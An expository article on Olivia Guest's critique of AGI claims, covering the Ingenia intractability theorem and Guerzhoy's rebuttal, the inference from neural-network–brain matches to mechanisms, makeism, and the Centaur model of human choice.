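# Olivia Guest's critique of AGI claims and of uncritical AI adoption in academia

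## Olivia Guest's research and the ideas her critique draws on

Olivia Guest is a computational cognitive scientist and associate professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. She studies the mind by building and analysing formal models, many of which run as computer programs. Her university staff profile, *Dr O. Guest (Olivia)*, lists three lines of research: what modelling contributes to the sciences of mind and brain, how people form categories and organise concepts, and a critical perspective on trends and ideology in artificial intelligence (AI).

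Guest makes three main claims in her critique of AI: that no feasible method can learn human-like AI from data, that AI systems are poor evidence about the human mind even when they behave much as people do, and that universities should refuse to adopt commercial AI products uncritically.

Guest makes all of these claims with co-authors. Iris van Rooij, professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud, is lead author of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which presents a proof, the Ingenia Theorem, that building human-like AI by learning from data is infeasible in practice. Andrea E. Martin, of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen, has written with Guest on what scientists may infer from models about minds and brains. Van Rooij and others joined Guest in writing an open letter and a position paper on AI in universities. Abeba Birhane,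 then at University College Dublin, wrote with her about whom the computational sciences serve.

### Computation and problems that take too long

Computationalism is the view that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. It does not require the brain to resemble a laptop, because many different algorithms and physical mechanisms can perform the same task. Brains, computers or even water pipes could sort a list, for example, and there are many procedures for doing so. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Van Rooij and colleagues grant computationalism for the sake of argument, so their dispute with AI companies is not over whether a machine could think in principle.

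The dispute is over what anyone can do in practice. A problem is computable if some algorithm can solve it, however long that takes. It is tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial of the input size n, such as n². If every algorithm needs a number that grows like 2ⁿ, the problem is intractable, though the difference hardly matters for small inputs.

| Input size | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
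|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| n = 100 | 10,000 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps per second, 10,000 steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second, while 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle an input only about ten units larger in the same time.

Most intractability results, including the Ingenia Theorem, depend on a class of problems called NP. These are yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. One example is whether a school can fit its exams into ten time slots without a clash, because a finished timetable is easy to check even if it is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this with a reduction, which shows that a fast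 method for the problem would also give a fast method for another problem already known to be NP-hard. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods, but nearly all complexity theorists assume it.

NP-hardness is a property of the general problem, and particular cases can be much easier. Software routinely solves large instances of NP-hard scheduling problems because real timetables have structure that the worst cases lack. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that exponential growth may be manageable when the exponent stays small. A hardness proof therefore applies to a practical task only to the extent that the formal problem matches that task.

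### Neural networks, AGI and the word "AI"

The systems at issue are mostly artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results, usually squashes the total into a fixed range, and passes it on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A "deep" network has many layers of units. In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists used small networks to model reading, memory and language. This approach was called connectionism, and Guest's early work belongs to it.

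Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can handle the open-ended range of problems people handle. Van Rooij and colleagues contrast a chess program, which works within a fixed board and fixed rules, with a person, who can play a game, wonder why the opponent left the room angry, and later use the episode in a novel. They treat this generality as a key property of human intelligence and so equate AGI with human-level AI.

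They also complain that "AI" means too many things at once, and set out a list of its meanings, which they call incomplete and overlapping:

| Kind of thing | Meanings of "AI" |
|---|---|
| Idea | Machines can recreate intelligence (AI-as-engineering); cognition is computation (AI-as-psychology, or computationalism); machines can replace people (AI-as-ideology); the label helps to sell products and win funding (AI-as-marketing) |
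| System | A model of some form of cognition; a program for one kind of task (narrow AI); a program for tasks of every kind (AGI); a program with human-level cognition |
| Field | Building narrow systems, for example in robotics or machine learning; pursuing AGI; using AI as an idea for building theories of the mind; all of this taken together |
| History | The changing practices that have gone under the name |
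| Organisational unit | A department, centre or research group with the label |

In the rest of the paper, van Rooij and colleagues use "AI-as-engineering" more narrowly, for the attempt to create AGI through machine learning. This is the project that Guest opposes and that their theorem concerns. They want to keep AI-as-psychology. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1983 that the field had two goals, to make computers do smart things and to simulate people to find out how people work. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the second goal has nearly disappeared, and they try to recover it in the paper.

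### The path model

What Guest expects of a good explanation is clearest in her work on method. Guest and Martin (2021), in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, argue that psychologists too often go from a loose idea straight to an experiment and a statistical test. They divide research into six levels, from the most abstract to the most concrete:

- **Framework:** a general stock of concepts, such as working memory or connectionism.
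- **Theory:** a proposition about causes that describes, explains or predicts some set of phenomena. Prospect theory, about choice under risk, is one of their examples.
- **Specification:** a formal description of the system that the theory implies, in mathematics, a diagram or sufficiently exact prose.
- **Implementation:** a working instance of the specification, usually computer code.
- **Hypothesis:** a narrow statement that an experiment can test, such as "group A will be faster than group B".
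- **Data:** the observations, together with the statistical models that researchers fit to them.

A researcher may move up the list at any time, but she may move down only while the results match her expectations. After a mismatch, she must go back up and resolve it before moving down again. If an experiment contradicts the hypothesis, making up a new hypothesis to fit the same data does not resolve the mismatch, and Guest and Martin call this scientific dishonesty. She may legitimately return to the theory, change it and work down to a new prediction.

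Guest and Martin borrow the term "path function" from thermodynamics, where it means a quantity that depends on the route taken as well as the end points. Two cities may be 100 km apart by road and 150 km by rail. Similarly, two studies might report identical data but differ in how much they explain, because only one arrived at its data through a specified and implemented theory. Guest and Martin think that much of psychology leaves theory, specification and implementation implicit, and they call the practice of writing them out "open theory", by analogy with open data.

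A pizza order serves as their worked example. A pizzeria offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza, and the customer wants as much food as possible. When a Twitter account pointed out that the single large pizza is the bigger order, many readers were surprised, and one objected that two pizzas are more than one. The specification treats each pizza as a circle and the amount of food as total area:

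- Two 12-inch pizzas: 2 × π × 6² = 72π, or about 226 square inches.
- One 18-inch pizza: π × 9² = 81π, or about 254 square inches.

The large pizza is 28 square inches bigger, which is an eighth more food. The people who got this wrong had learned the formula for the area of a circle at school. They would probably have said they were comparing amounts of food, but they were counting pizzas. Guest and Martin use the term "pizza problem" for this kind of gap between the model people think they are using and the one they actually use. While then writing the model in Python, they notice that the formula should add up the pizzas one by one, so that it also covers an order of one 11-inch and one 13-inch pizza. This changes the specification but not the verbal description.

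The calculation does not settle whether the customer should care about area. The two small pizzas have about 75 inches of edge and the large one only 57, so the offer is good for someone who likes crust. Formalising an idea shows what follows from its assumptions and lets other people see and dispute them, but it cannot show that the assumptions are right. The same limit applies to the Ingenia Theorem, which is about one formal specification of what AI engineers are trying to do.

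Guest and Martin use argument more than measurement to support the path model as a diagnosis of psychology. They observe that failures to replicate have mostly affected areas with little formal modelling. Those areas may differ from the rest of psychology in other ways, and the paper includes no test of whether adding models makes findings more reliable.

### Networks as tools for testing theories

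Guest was already working this way before she and Martin described it. In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* (2017), she and Bradley Love, a cognitive scientist at University College London, asked what the brain's code must be like for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to work despite its low resolution. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which peak five or six seconds after neural activity that can itself last milliseconds. Each voxel, the smallest unit of the image, covers roughly a million neurons. Yet researchers using fMRI can often recover which stimuli the brain represents as similar.

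They answer that the code must be smooth. Neural activity has to vary gradually enough over space and time for its differences to survive in the blurred signal. Similar inputs must also produce similar internal representations, which they call functional smoothness. Two coding schemes from engineering lack functional smoothness. Factorial coding gives every combination of features a pattern unrelated to all the others, and hash coding assigns outputs that look arbitrary. If the brain used only such codes, its response to a robin would be no closer to its response to a sparrow than to its response to a car.

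Guest and Love then simulated a series of codes that neural networks use. The simplest, vector space coding, represents a stimulus as a list of its features. Gain control squashes each feature's value, matrix multiplication takes weighted sums of the values, and a perceptron does both. They also stacked perceptrons into networks of two to eight layers with random weights. All of these codes preserved some similarity, but deeper layers preserved less. Functional smoothness, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 in a one-layer network to 0.22 at the eighth layer.

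A trained network behaved in much the same way. Guest and Love showed 40 new photographs to Inception-v3 GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on millions of labelled pictures. In a middle layer, the network represented lions as more similar to robins than to guitars, but in a late layer it represented a tiger as no more similar to a lion than to a banjo.

These results rule out some neural codes as complete explanations. They show that deep networks are compatible with the success of fMRI, not that the brain is a deep network. Guest and Love went further only conditionally, saying that if later layers correspond to later stages of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, imaging should work less well in those stages. They were less cautious about the classifier, describing its accuracy on test pictures as human-level. Van Rooij and colleagues later warned against treating such scores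 as evidence of human-likeness.

In the later paper *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) examined which details of a network model matter theoretically. Some psychologists train a network on a task, damage it, and compare its errors with those of patients with brain injuries. They have damaged networks by cutting connections, removing units, adding noise to the weights or to the units' activity, or shrinking all the weights by the same factor. In many reports, researchers used one method and assumed that the choice made no important difference. Guest and her colleagues tested that assumption on two published models.

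One was a model of knowledge about objects by Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues. Patients with a form of encephalitis typically have more trouble with living things than with artefacts, while patients with semantic dementia usually lose knowledge of both equally. Lambon Ralph's group had produced the encephalitis pattern by adding noise to the model's weights and the dementia pattern by cutting connections, and they proposed that the two illnesses do different types of damage. Only one of Guest and colleagues' two replications succeeded. They traced the difference to the training examples, in particular to how many features the animals and artefacts had and how those features occurred together. With an older training set for the same model, cutting connections harmed the naming of artefacts more than the naming of animals, the reverse of the encephalitis pattern.

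In the other model, a network that had learned routine sequences of actions, every method except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects. The training data therefore determine whether the way a researcher damages a network changes the conclusion. A match between a damaged network and a group of patients may owe as much to the chosen training examples as to the theory under test. Van Rooij and colleagues cite both this study and the one with Love as sound uses of simulation, because they explore what a theory permits without trying to build a replica of a mind.

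### Replication, and whom the field serves

Guest has also worked on replication as an editor of ReScience C, a free, open-access journal for new, open-source versions of published computational studies. Its website, which still gives her earlier rank of assistant professor, lists her and the French researcher Nicolas Rougier as editors-in-chief. The journal distinguishes reproduction, running the same computation on the same data, from replication, changing details that everyone believes should not matter and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. It accepts failed replications, and authors may not submit replications of their own work or that of close collaborators.

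Her criticism of the computational sciences is political as well as methodological. *Towards decolonising computational sciences* (Birhane and Guest, 2020; journal version 2021) argues that fields from psychology to machine learning treat the white Western man as the neutral standard, serve people who fit it, and exclude women of colour, especially Black women. Birhane and Guest point out that Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who helped to found modern statistics, were eugenicists. They also give recent examples. When Birhane ran pixelated photographs of her own face through a program that sharpens images, it returned faces that were whiter and less feminine. They also counted 47 papers from a single publisher's platform in 2020 that claimed to predict gender by algorithm, an aim they regard as scientifically baseless.

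They reject remedies that focus on individuals. They give the example of a diversity board made up of white women, which can look like reform while leaving the structure unchanged. They would rather place the burden on those who write, review, edit and fund research, so that junior scholars no longer have to campaign for retractions.

The article is a position statement, and its numbers are its weakest part. Birhane and Guest contrast the share of British professors who are Black women (under 2%) with the share of members of parliament who are from ethnic minorities (10%). These figures are not comparable, because the second includes men and all ethnic minorities, and neither is specific to computing. The historical examples and the image program are better evidence that such bias exists than of how common it is. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the article when they list AI-as-ideology among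 the meanings of "AI". In later work on universities, Guest again favors changing institutions over changing individuals.

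## The argument that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Several AI companies have said that machine learning, continued at its present pace, will inevitably produce AGI soon. Van Rooij, Guest, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich responded with the Ingenia Theorem in a peer-reviewed article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*. They turn the companies' aim into a formal problem, simplify it in the companies' favour, and prove that even the simplified problem is intractable.

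### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and s is n bits long. The examples come from a probability distribution D over the situations people might face and what they might do in them. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that is human-like in situation s.

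Van Rooij and colleagues call Dr. Ingenia's problem AI-by-Learning:

- **Given:** a whole number K and a way of drawing examples from D.
- **Task:** find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

K is the memory available to store the program. The left side of the inequality is the probability that A picks a human-like behaviour in a situation drawn from D. On the right side, |Bₛ|/|B| is the score of blind guessing and ε(n) is the required improvement over it. The probability δ(n) allows for unlucky samples. Both δ and ε can be very small, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

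This requirement is weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 are human-like in each situation, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², Dr. Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time. With δ(n) = 1/n, the method may fail to find such a program in 99 attempts out of 100.

Van Rooij and colleagues make other concessions. Dr. Ingenia's data contain no errors or sampling bias, whereas real companies train largely on material scraped from the internet without its context. She may use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Because the paper grants computationalism, a program that behaves like D exists. The candidate programs may all run quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding one rather than in running it. Each concession makes the formal problem easier, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real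 one must be at least as hard.

### The reduction

The proof borrows its hardness from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example pairs a string x of n bits with a single bit y, and there is a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

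The extra term in the chance case is negligible. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, it equals 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The task is to say which case holds. The complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. Van Rooij and colleagues use Perfect-vs-Chance only as a tool, and acknowledge that it is a somewhat unnatural problem with no special connection to human cognition.

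Suppose that someone had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K = k. There are now only two behaviours, 0 and 1, so blind guessing scores 1/2.
2. Run M many times on fresh examples. Each run produces a candidate program.
3. Test every candidate on new examples and count how often it is right.
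4. Take the best candidate. If it scores clearly above 1/2, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run of M has at least a δ(n) probability of returning one that scores 1/2 + ε(n) or better. In the chance case no program of the permitted length has more than a negligible advantage, so M cannot return a good one.

The number of repetitions needed is manageable. Suppose M succeeds in one run out of 100 and its successful programs are right 51% of the time. The probability that 1,000 runs all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Testing each of the 1,000 candidates on a million new examples gives scores with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, which is small enough to easily distinguish 51% from 50%. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n, so a fast M would yield a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.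 If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would consume astronomical resources, including both time and samples. But if a perfect program exists, the number of samples needed can be modest. Suppose the perfect program is at most 1,000 bits long, and Dr. Ingenia collects 70,000 random examples. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of that length or shorter. The probability that any of them fits all the examples and is still wrong more than 1% of the time is below 1 in 10,000. She could therefore use any program this short that fits the examples. The problem is hard because she has no fast way to find one among so many candidates.

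### What the theorem takes for granted

The procedure built from M is randomised and has a small probability of error. BPP is the class of problems that such procedures can solve in polynomial time. The theorem therefore assumes that some problems in NP lie outside BPP, written NP ⊄ BPP. This assumption implies the more famous conjecture P ≠ NP, which means that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

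No one has proved either statement. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats P versus NP as open and discusses whether AI might change that. The proof would fail if the assumption were false, but this is a minor weakness because most complexity theorists believe both statements.

A larger limitation is that the theorem doesn't estimate how much computation learning would take. NP ⊄ BPP rules out polynomial time, but it leaves room for methods whose running time grows only a little faster than any polynomial. The theorem also doesn't give a value of n above which learning becomes impractical. Guest nonetheless made a claim about physical limits in Radboud's announcement of the paper, which ScienceBlog carried. After van Rooij pointed out that people in conversation can draw on something they heard a year or half a lifetime earlier,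 Guest added that there would never be enough computing power for machine learning to match this, because "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close".

A rough calculation shows the intuition behind that statement. Ten minutes of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 1,500 words. Even with only two options for each word, there are 2¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10⁴⁵¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But a huge number of possible inputs does not make a task unlearnable. A grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels can show about 10²³⁶ different patterns, yet in the 1990s neural networks learned to read handwritten digits on grids of that size by picking up regularities that carry over to patterns outside their training data. Whether human conversation has enough regularity of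 this kind is an empirical question that counting possible conversations does not answer.

### From the theorem to claims about AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues mainly conclude that calling AGI "inevitable" is unjustified. They describe building AGI as a search through possible programs. They argue that such a search is bound to succeed in practice only if there is a tractable procedure that provably finds its target, and that by their theorem no such procedure exists. They also say that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of a mind.

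The claim that AGI is not inevitable is much easier to defend than the claim that it is astronomically improbable. Engineers may fail to build something that is possible in principle, so a company that calls AGI inevitable needs to argue for it, with or without the theorem. But van Rooij and colleagues ask for more than confidence normally requires. A school needs only a method that works on its own exam timetable. Similarly, AI companies need only one that works on human behaviour, and they could have good evidence that it does without a general proof. So far the theorem gives no reason to think such evidence is impossible.

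Van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to existing systems. They argue that engineers produce every system with either a tractable procedure or one that they stopped early, so no existing system can have solved AI-by-Learning. They infer that such systems are wrong in exponentially many situations and call them "decoys". If a system seems very human-like, they say, its testers have not been critical enough. They cite studies in which the likeness disappeared under harder tests. They also cite Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models were often products of the researchers' choice of metric.

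These studies are good evidence about the models they tested but weak evidence for the theorem's relevance, because one would expect the same failures from merely immature systems. A program can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly always. If situations are 1,500 bits long and equally likely, a program that errs on one in a million errs on about 2¹⁴⁸⁰ of them.

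The inference is harder still to reconcile with chatbots' replies to questions. AI-by-Learning requires only a non-negligible improvement on blind guessing, and van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to achieve even that. Yet a chatbot's reply to a question is often sensible, while a random string of bits almost never is. They could answer that the theorem concerns how the problem scales, so success in short exchanges need not carry over to situations of full human complexity. That may be so, but establishing it would require tests on long and complex tasks.

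Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers cannot avoid the theorem by building cognition piece by piece. If engineers could tractably model each part of cognition and tractably combine the parts, they would have a tractable way to model the whole, which contradicts the theorem. At least one of the two steps must therefore be intractable. This argument is valid, but any doubt about its premise that the whole is intractable also applies to its conclusion. They add that language, reasoning and perception are each open-ended enough for the theorem to apply to them directly. This claim is easier to test, since engineers have built systems for parts of perception.

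### Does the theorem apply to human behaviour?

The most damaging objection concerns the distribution D. Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, first circulated his rebuttal in 2024 and later published it in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. He summarises it in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026). He accepts that van Rooij and colleagues have proved something under standard assumptions, but says it is a different claim from the one they announce.

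In the story, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the formal problem it can be any distribution, and a method solves AI-by-Learning only if it works for every D for which a suitable program exists. The reduction needs D to be unrestricted because it applies M to the artificial distributions from Hirahara's result. So no fast method can learn every distribution that is easy to sample from, but human behaviour may or may not be among the hard ones.

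This also defeats the argument that the formal problem is easier than the real one. Clean data and a low bar for success make it easier, but requiring one method to work on every distribution makes it harder, perhaps vastly so. The theorem therefore does not set a minimum difficulty for the real task.

Nothing in the proof refers to people, so the same steps apply to other subjects. If s is a photograph and b is the name of the object in it, the same reasoning would show that no fast method can learn to label photographs better than chance. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has a version with 1,000 categories, where guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Neural networks have done far better than that since 2012. This doesn't make the theorem false, because there are still artificial distributions over images that no fast method could learn, but photographs of real objects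 are evidently not like those. To show that human behaviour is different from photographs in this respect, van Rooij and colleagues would need an argument about human behaviour, which the proof does not include.

The problem with the argument is more serious than a missing step. They grant that some program generates human-like behaviour. A "learner" that ignores all data and prints that program would be fast and would solve the problem for human behaviour perfectly. This is useless to an engineer, because nobody knows the program, but it means that a single distribution with a fixed generating program can never be intractable to learn in the formal sense. Only a family of distributions can be, because the learner then has to find out which member its data come from.

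How well a learner does therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Many image networks, for example, treat a shape much the same wherever it appears in an image. This bias helps with photographs but would be useless on images with scrambled pixels. The theorem implies that no bias suits every distribution, but it does not determine whether some bias suits human behaviour.

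Children observe other people for some years and come to behave like them, which suggests that a tractable procedure for learning human-like behaviour exists. Noam Chomsky and colleagues, whose criticism of ChatGPT Guerzhoy discusses, stress how quickly children acquire language and from how little data. Van Rooij herself proposed in 2008 that human cognition is limited to tractable computations. If so, a child's learning is a tractable procedure that turns examples of human behaviour into human-like behaviour. One reasonable reply is that children start with brains shaped by evolution, which engineers lack, but this moves the dispute from complexity theory to which biases engineers can find and build in.

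To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that learning it is hard for methods with realistic biases. Guerzhoy thinks that human-level language is inherently difficult to formalise and that the science of cognition is too undeveloped for such proofs. Restricting the claim to a hard subset of human behaviour would raise the same problem, since one would have to specify the subset and prove that it is hard. People's ability, in principle, to carry out any computation with pen and paper would not show that their behaviour is hard to learn if the instructions are part of the situation. A system would then only have to learn to follow instructions, rather than discover a hidden program from examples.

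Van Rooij, Guest and their co-authors are not known to have published a reply to the rebuttal. Guerzhoy is right on the central point that the reduction is sound but does not establish that human-like AI is infeasible to learn. He is less convincing when he suggests that they may have been influenced by the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words. The theorem covers every learning method, including ones that do not resemble language models, and does not depend on that comparison.

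Refuting the proof also does not show that AGI is feasible. Human behaviour may still be too varied to learn with any inductive bias that engineers can find, or the data may leave out too much of what people know. Evidence about actual systems bears on these possibilities more than a worst-case theorem does.

### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy also makes an argument that does not depend on the details of the proof. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps one that we notice only because we could not exist where it had not happened. Few experts doubt that P ≠ NP, but Guerzhoy finds that doubt more reasonable than believing in such an event. He concludes that anyone who takes a physical view of the mind and assumes P ≠ NP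 in this debate may be begging the question.

It is easier to reject the premise that producing such organisms is intractable than to accept that P = NP, and Guerzhoy's own appeal to evolution has some force against that premise. Van Rooij and colleagues state in their abstract that creating systems with human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable, and the existence of humans is at least awkward for such a broad claim.

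The example of evolution has less force against the theorem. Evolution never had to solve AI-by-Learning, because it had no sample of human behaviour to match and could have produced something quite different. A single success on one planet does not contradict a statement about how the required computation grows with n. And evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success is little evidence of what companies can do in a few decades with the computers they can afford. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that companies can build a system with human-level language. He expects that if anyone does, the demonstration will come before any formal proof that it is possible.

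## What AI systems can and cannot show about the human mind

Guest's claim that AI systems are poor evidence about the mind does not depend on whether human-like AI is feasible. A system could behave exactly as people do and still work in a completely different way, in which case psychologists would learn little from its success about how people think.

### From matching the brain to explaining it

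Cognitive computational neuroscientists compare neural networks with behaviour and brain recordings in order to find the mechanisms of cognition. They may train a network to label photographs, for example, and then find that activity in its layers correlates with activity in the visual areas of the brain. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, warn that such findings invite a fallacious argument:

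- If the model works as the brain does, it will match data from the brain.
- The model matches data from the brain.
- Therefore, the model works as the brain does.

Logicians call this affirming the consequent, an inference whose premises can both be true while its conclusion is false. If it rained overnight, the street is wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning truck may have wet it.

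The argument becomes valid if its first premise is reversed to say that if the model matches the data, it works as the brain does, but this premise is false. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network that does well on ordinary photographs will label it a gibbon. Correlations with brain data can also arise without a shared mechanism. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary study by Guido Meijer, who found that the activity of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

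They also accuse the field of a double standard. Researchers take it as a sign that a network works as people do when it matches them, but when it fails to, they usually modify the network rather than conclude that it is unlike a brain. Modifying the network is sometimes reasonable, because a failed prediction shows that some part of a model is wrong but not which part. It becomes a mistake if no failure could count against the approach.

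Guest and Martin support their diagnosis with quotations. One team wrote that its network "fully explains" its recordings from a visual area of the brain. Others wrote that a match "may" indicate a shared mechanism, wording that Guest and Martin accept is safer. Guest and Martin did not count how often researchers use each kind of wording, so the quotations are better evidence that the fallacy is tempting than that it is common.

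The reason a match proves so little is multiple realisability. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look the same and keep the same time, one clockwork and the other digital. Nobody could learn how the cogs work by opening the digital clock. Sorting algorithms show the same thing more exactly. Here are two ways to sort the list 5, 2, 4, 1:

- **Selection sort** finds the smallest number, moves it to the front, and repeats this with the remaining numbers.
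- **Merge sort** splits the list into 5, 2 and 4, 1, sorts these into 2, 5 and 1, 4, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers.

Selection sort and merge sort are two methods of putting numbers in order, and they give the same result for every list. No test of their outputs could reveal which one a computer is running, but the time it takes might. For 1,000 numbers, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort at most 8,977. Psychologists similarly use response times, errors and the effects of brain damage to choose between theories that predict the same answers. Guest and Martin allow for such evidence when they say that one cannot safely infer a shared mechanism "without further constraints".

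### How much a good match proves

A neuroscientist could reply that science rarely proves anything by deduction, and that a good match still makes a model more probable. This is correct. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the model works like the brain) / P(match if it works differently)

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of working like the brain, and that a brain-like model would match the data 90% of the time. A match raises the probability that the model works like the brain to 50% if models that work differently would match 10% of the time, but only to about 11% if they would match 80% of the time.

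The reply therefore shows that correlation can still be evidence, but its strength depends on how easily a wrong model could have produced the same match. A large network may produce one very easily even if it is wrong, especially if researchers trained it on human data or picked it from many candidates because it correlated best. Researchers still need to compare the network with rival models that use different mechanisms, on tests where the models should give different results.

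Guest and Martin say that probabilistic arguments face the same constraints as deductive ones. They also point out that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and works only when there are good explanations to choose from, which they suspect their field does not yet have. Their argument is much more convincing as a demand for tests that a wrong model would fail than as a charge of fallacy, because that charge would count against nearly every successful prediction in science.

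They also ask researchers to name which property of a network is supposed to be the brain's mechanism. Deep networks and brains both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but this describes everything the brain does, so it doesn't explain how the brain does any particular thing.

### Makeism and its alternative

Van Rooij and colleagues use the name "makeism" for a family of beliefs about building minds. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, divide it into three claims, any of which a makeist may draw from computationalism:

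- People can recreate cognition in a computer.
- Recreating cognition would explain it.
- Nobody can explain cognition without recreating it.

The Ingenia Theorem is relevant only to the claim that people can recreate cognition, and Guerzhoy's objection greatly weakens it as an argument against that claim. The other claims are doubtful whether or not the theorem applies to human behaviour, since metalworkers made good steel for centuries without knowing why it was hard, and astronomers explain stars without making them.

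Van Rooij and colleagues would keep AI as a source of tools, including formalisms, proofs and simulations, for developing theories of the mind without trying to build one. A theorist describes some capacity formally, works out what the description implies, and revises it if the implications are implausible. For example, one theory associated with the philosopher Paul Thagard is that people decide what to believe by accepting the set of propositions that fits together best. With 100 propositions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, and Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proved in 1998 that finding the best one is NP-hard. If human thinking is tractable, people therefore cannot be doing exactly this for every set of propositions. The theorist might restrict the theory to cases with few conflicts between propositions, and then test whether people do worse when there are many.

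Psychologists still have reason to write programs. Guest and Martin's path model includes an implementation step because running code exposes gaps in a theory. They disagree with makeists about what a working program proves.

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the phrase "reverse engineering". They compare European attempts to copy Chinese porcelain with the Eastern Bloc's copying of IBM's System/360 computers. A copy of a substance succeeds once it has all the relevant properties of the original, so Josiah Spode still made a kind of porcelain when he added bone ash from cattle. With computers, such a resemblance does not show that two machines run the same program. Guest and colleagues argue that neuroscientists who look for correlations and structural similarity treat the mind as a substance, even though they officially regard it as a computer. The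 comparison usefully exposes this inconsistency, but the criticism applies only to researchers who infer a shared computation from the resemblance alone.

Guest and Martin's *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2024) distinguishes the classical connectionism of the 1980s and 1990s from a modern form that relies on very deep networks and huge datasets. In a University of Sussex talk on the work, *The metatheoretical calculus of connectionism*, Guest said the two differ in goals, mechanisms and scientific questions. The distinction explains how she can defend small network models, including her own, while rejecting most claims about large ones. Size alone does not determine whether a model tests a theory, however, and a large network could do so if researchers stated in advance what it should and should not reproduce.

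### Centaur

Centaur is a good test of these arguments, because it predicts human choices better than many psychological theories do. Marcel Binz and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained a small set of added weights on Psych-101, a text dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices.

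Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not been trained on. Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. The corresponding average errors, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure. Its internal activity predicted fMRI recordings better than Llama's did, although it had not been trained on any brain data.

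Binz and colleagues described a model that predicts behaviour across many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues replied that Centaur, the model Binz's team built, is a model without a theory. In one of the memory tests Bowers's team ran, Centaur recalled 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Guest and Martin had complained in 2023 that researchers use networks with superhuman memory without counting that memory against the networks, and the digit test result clearly should count against Centaur.

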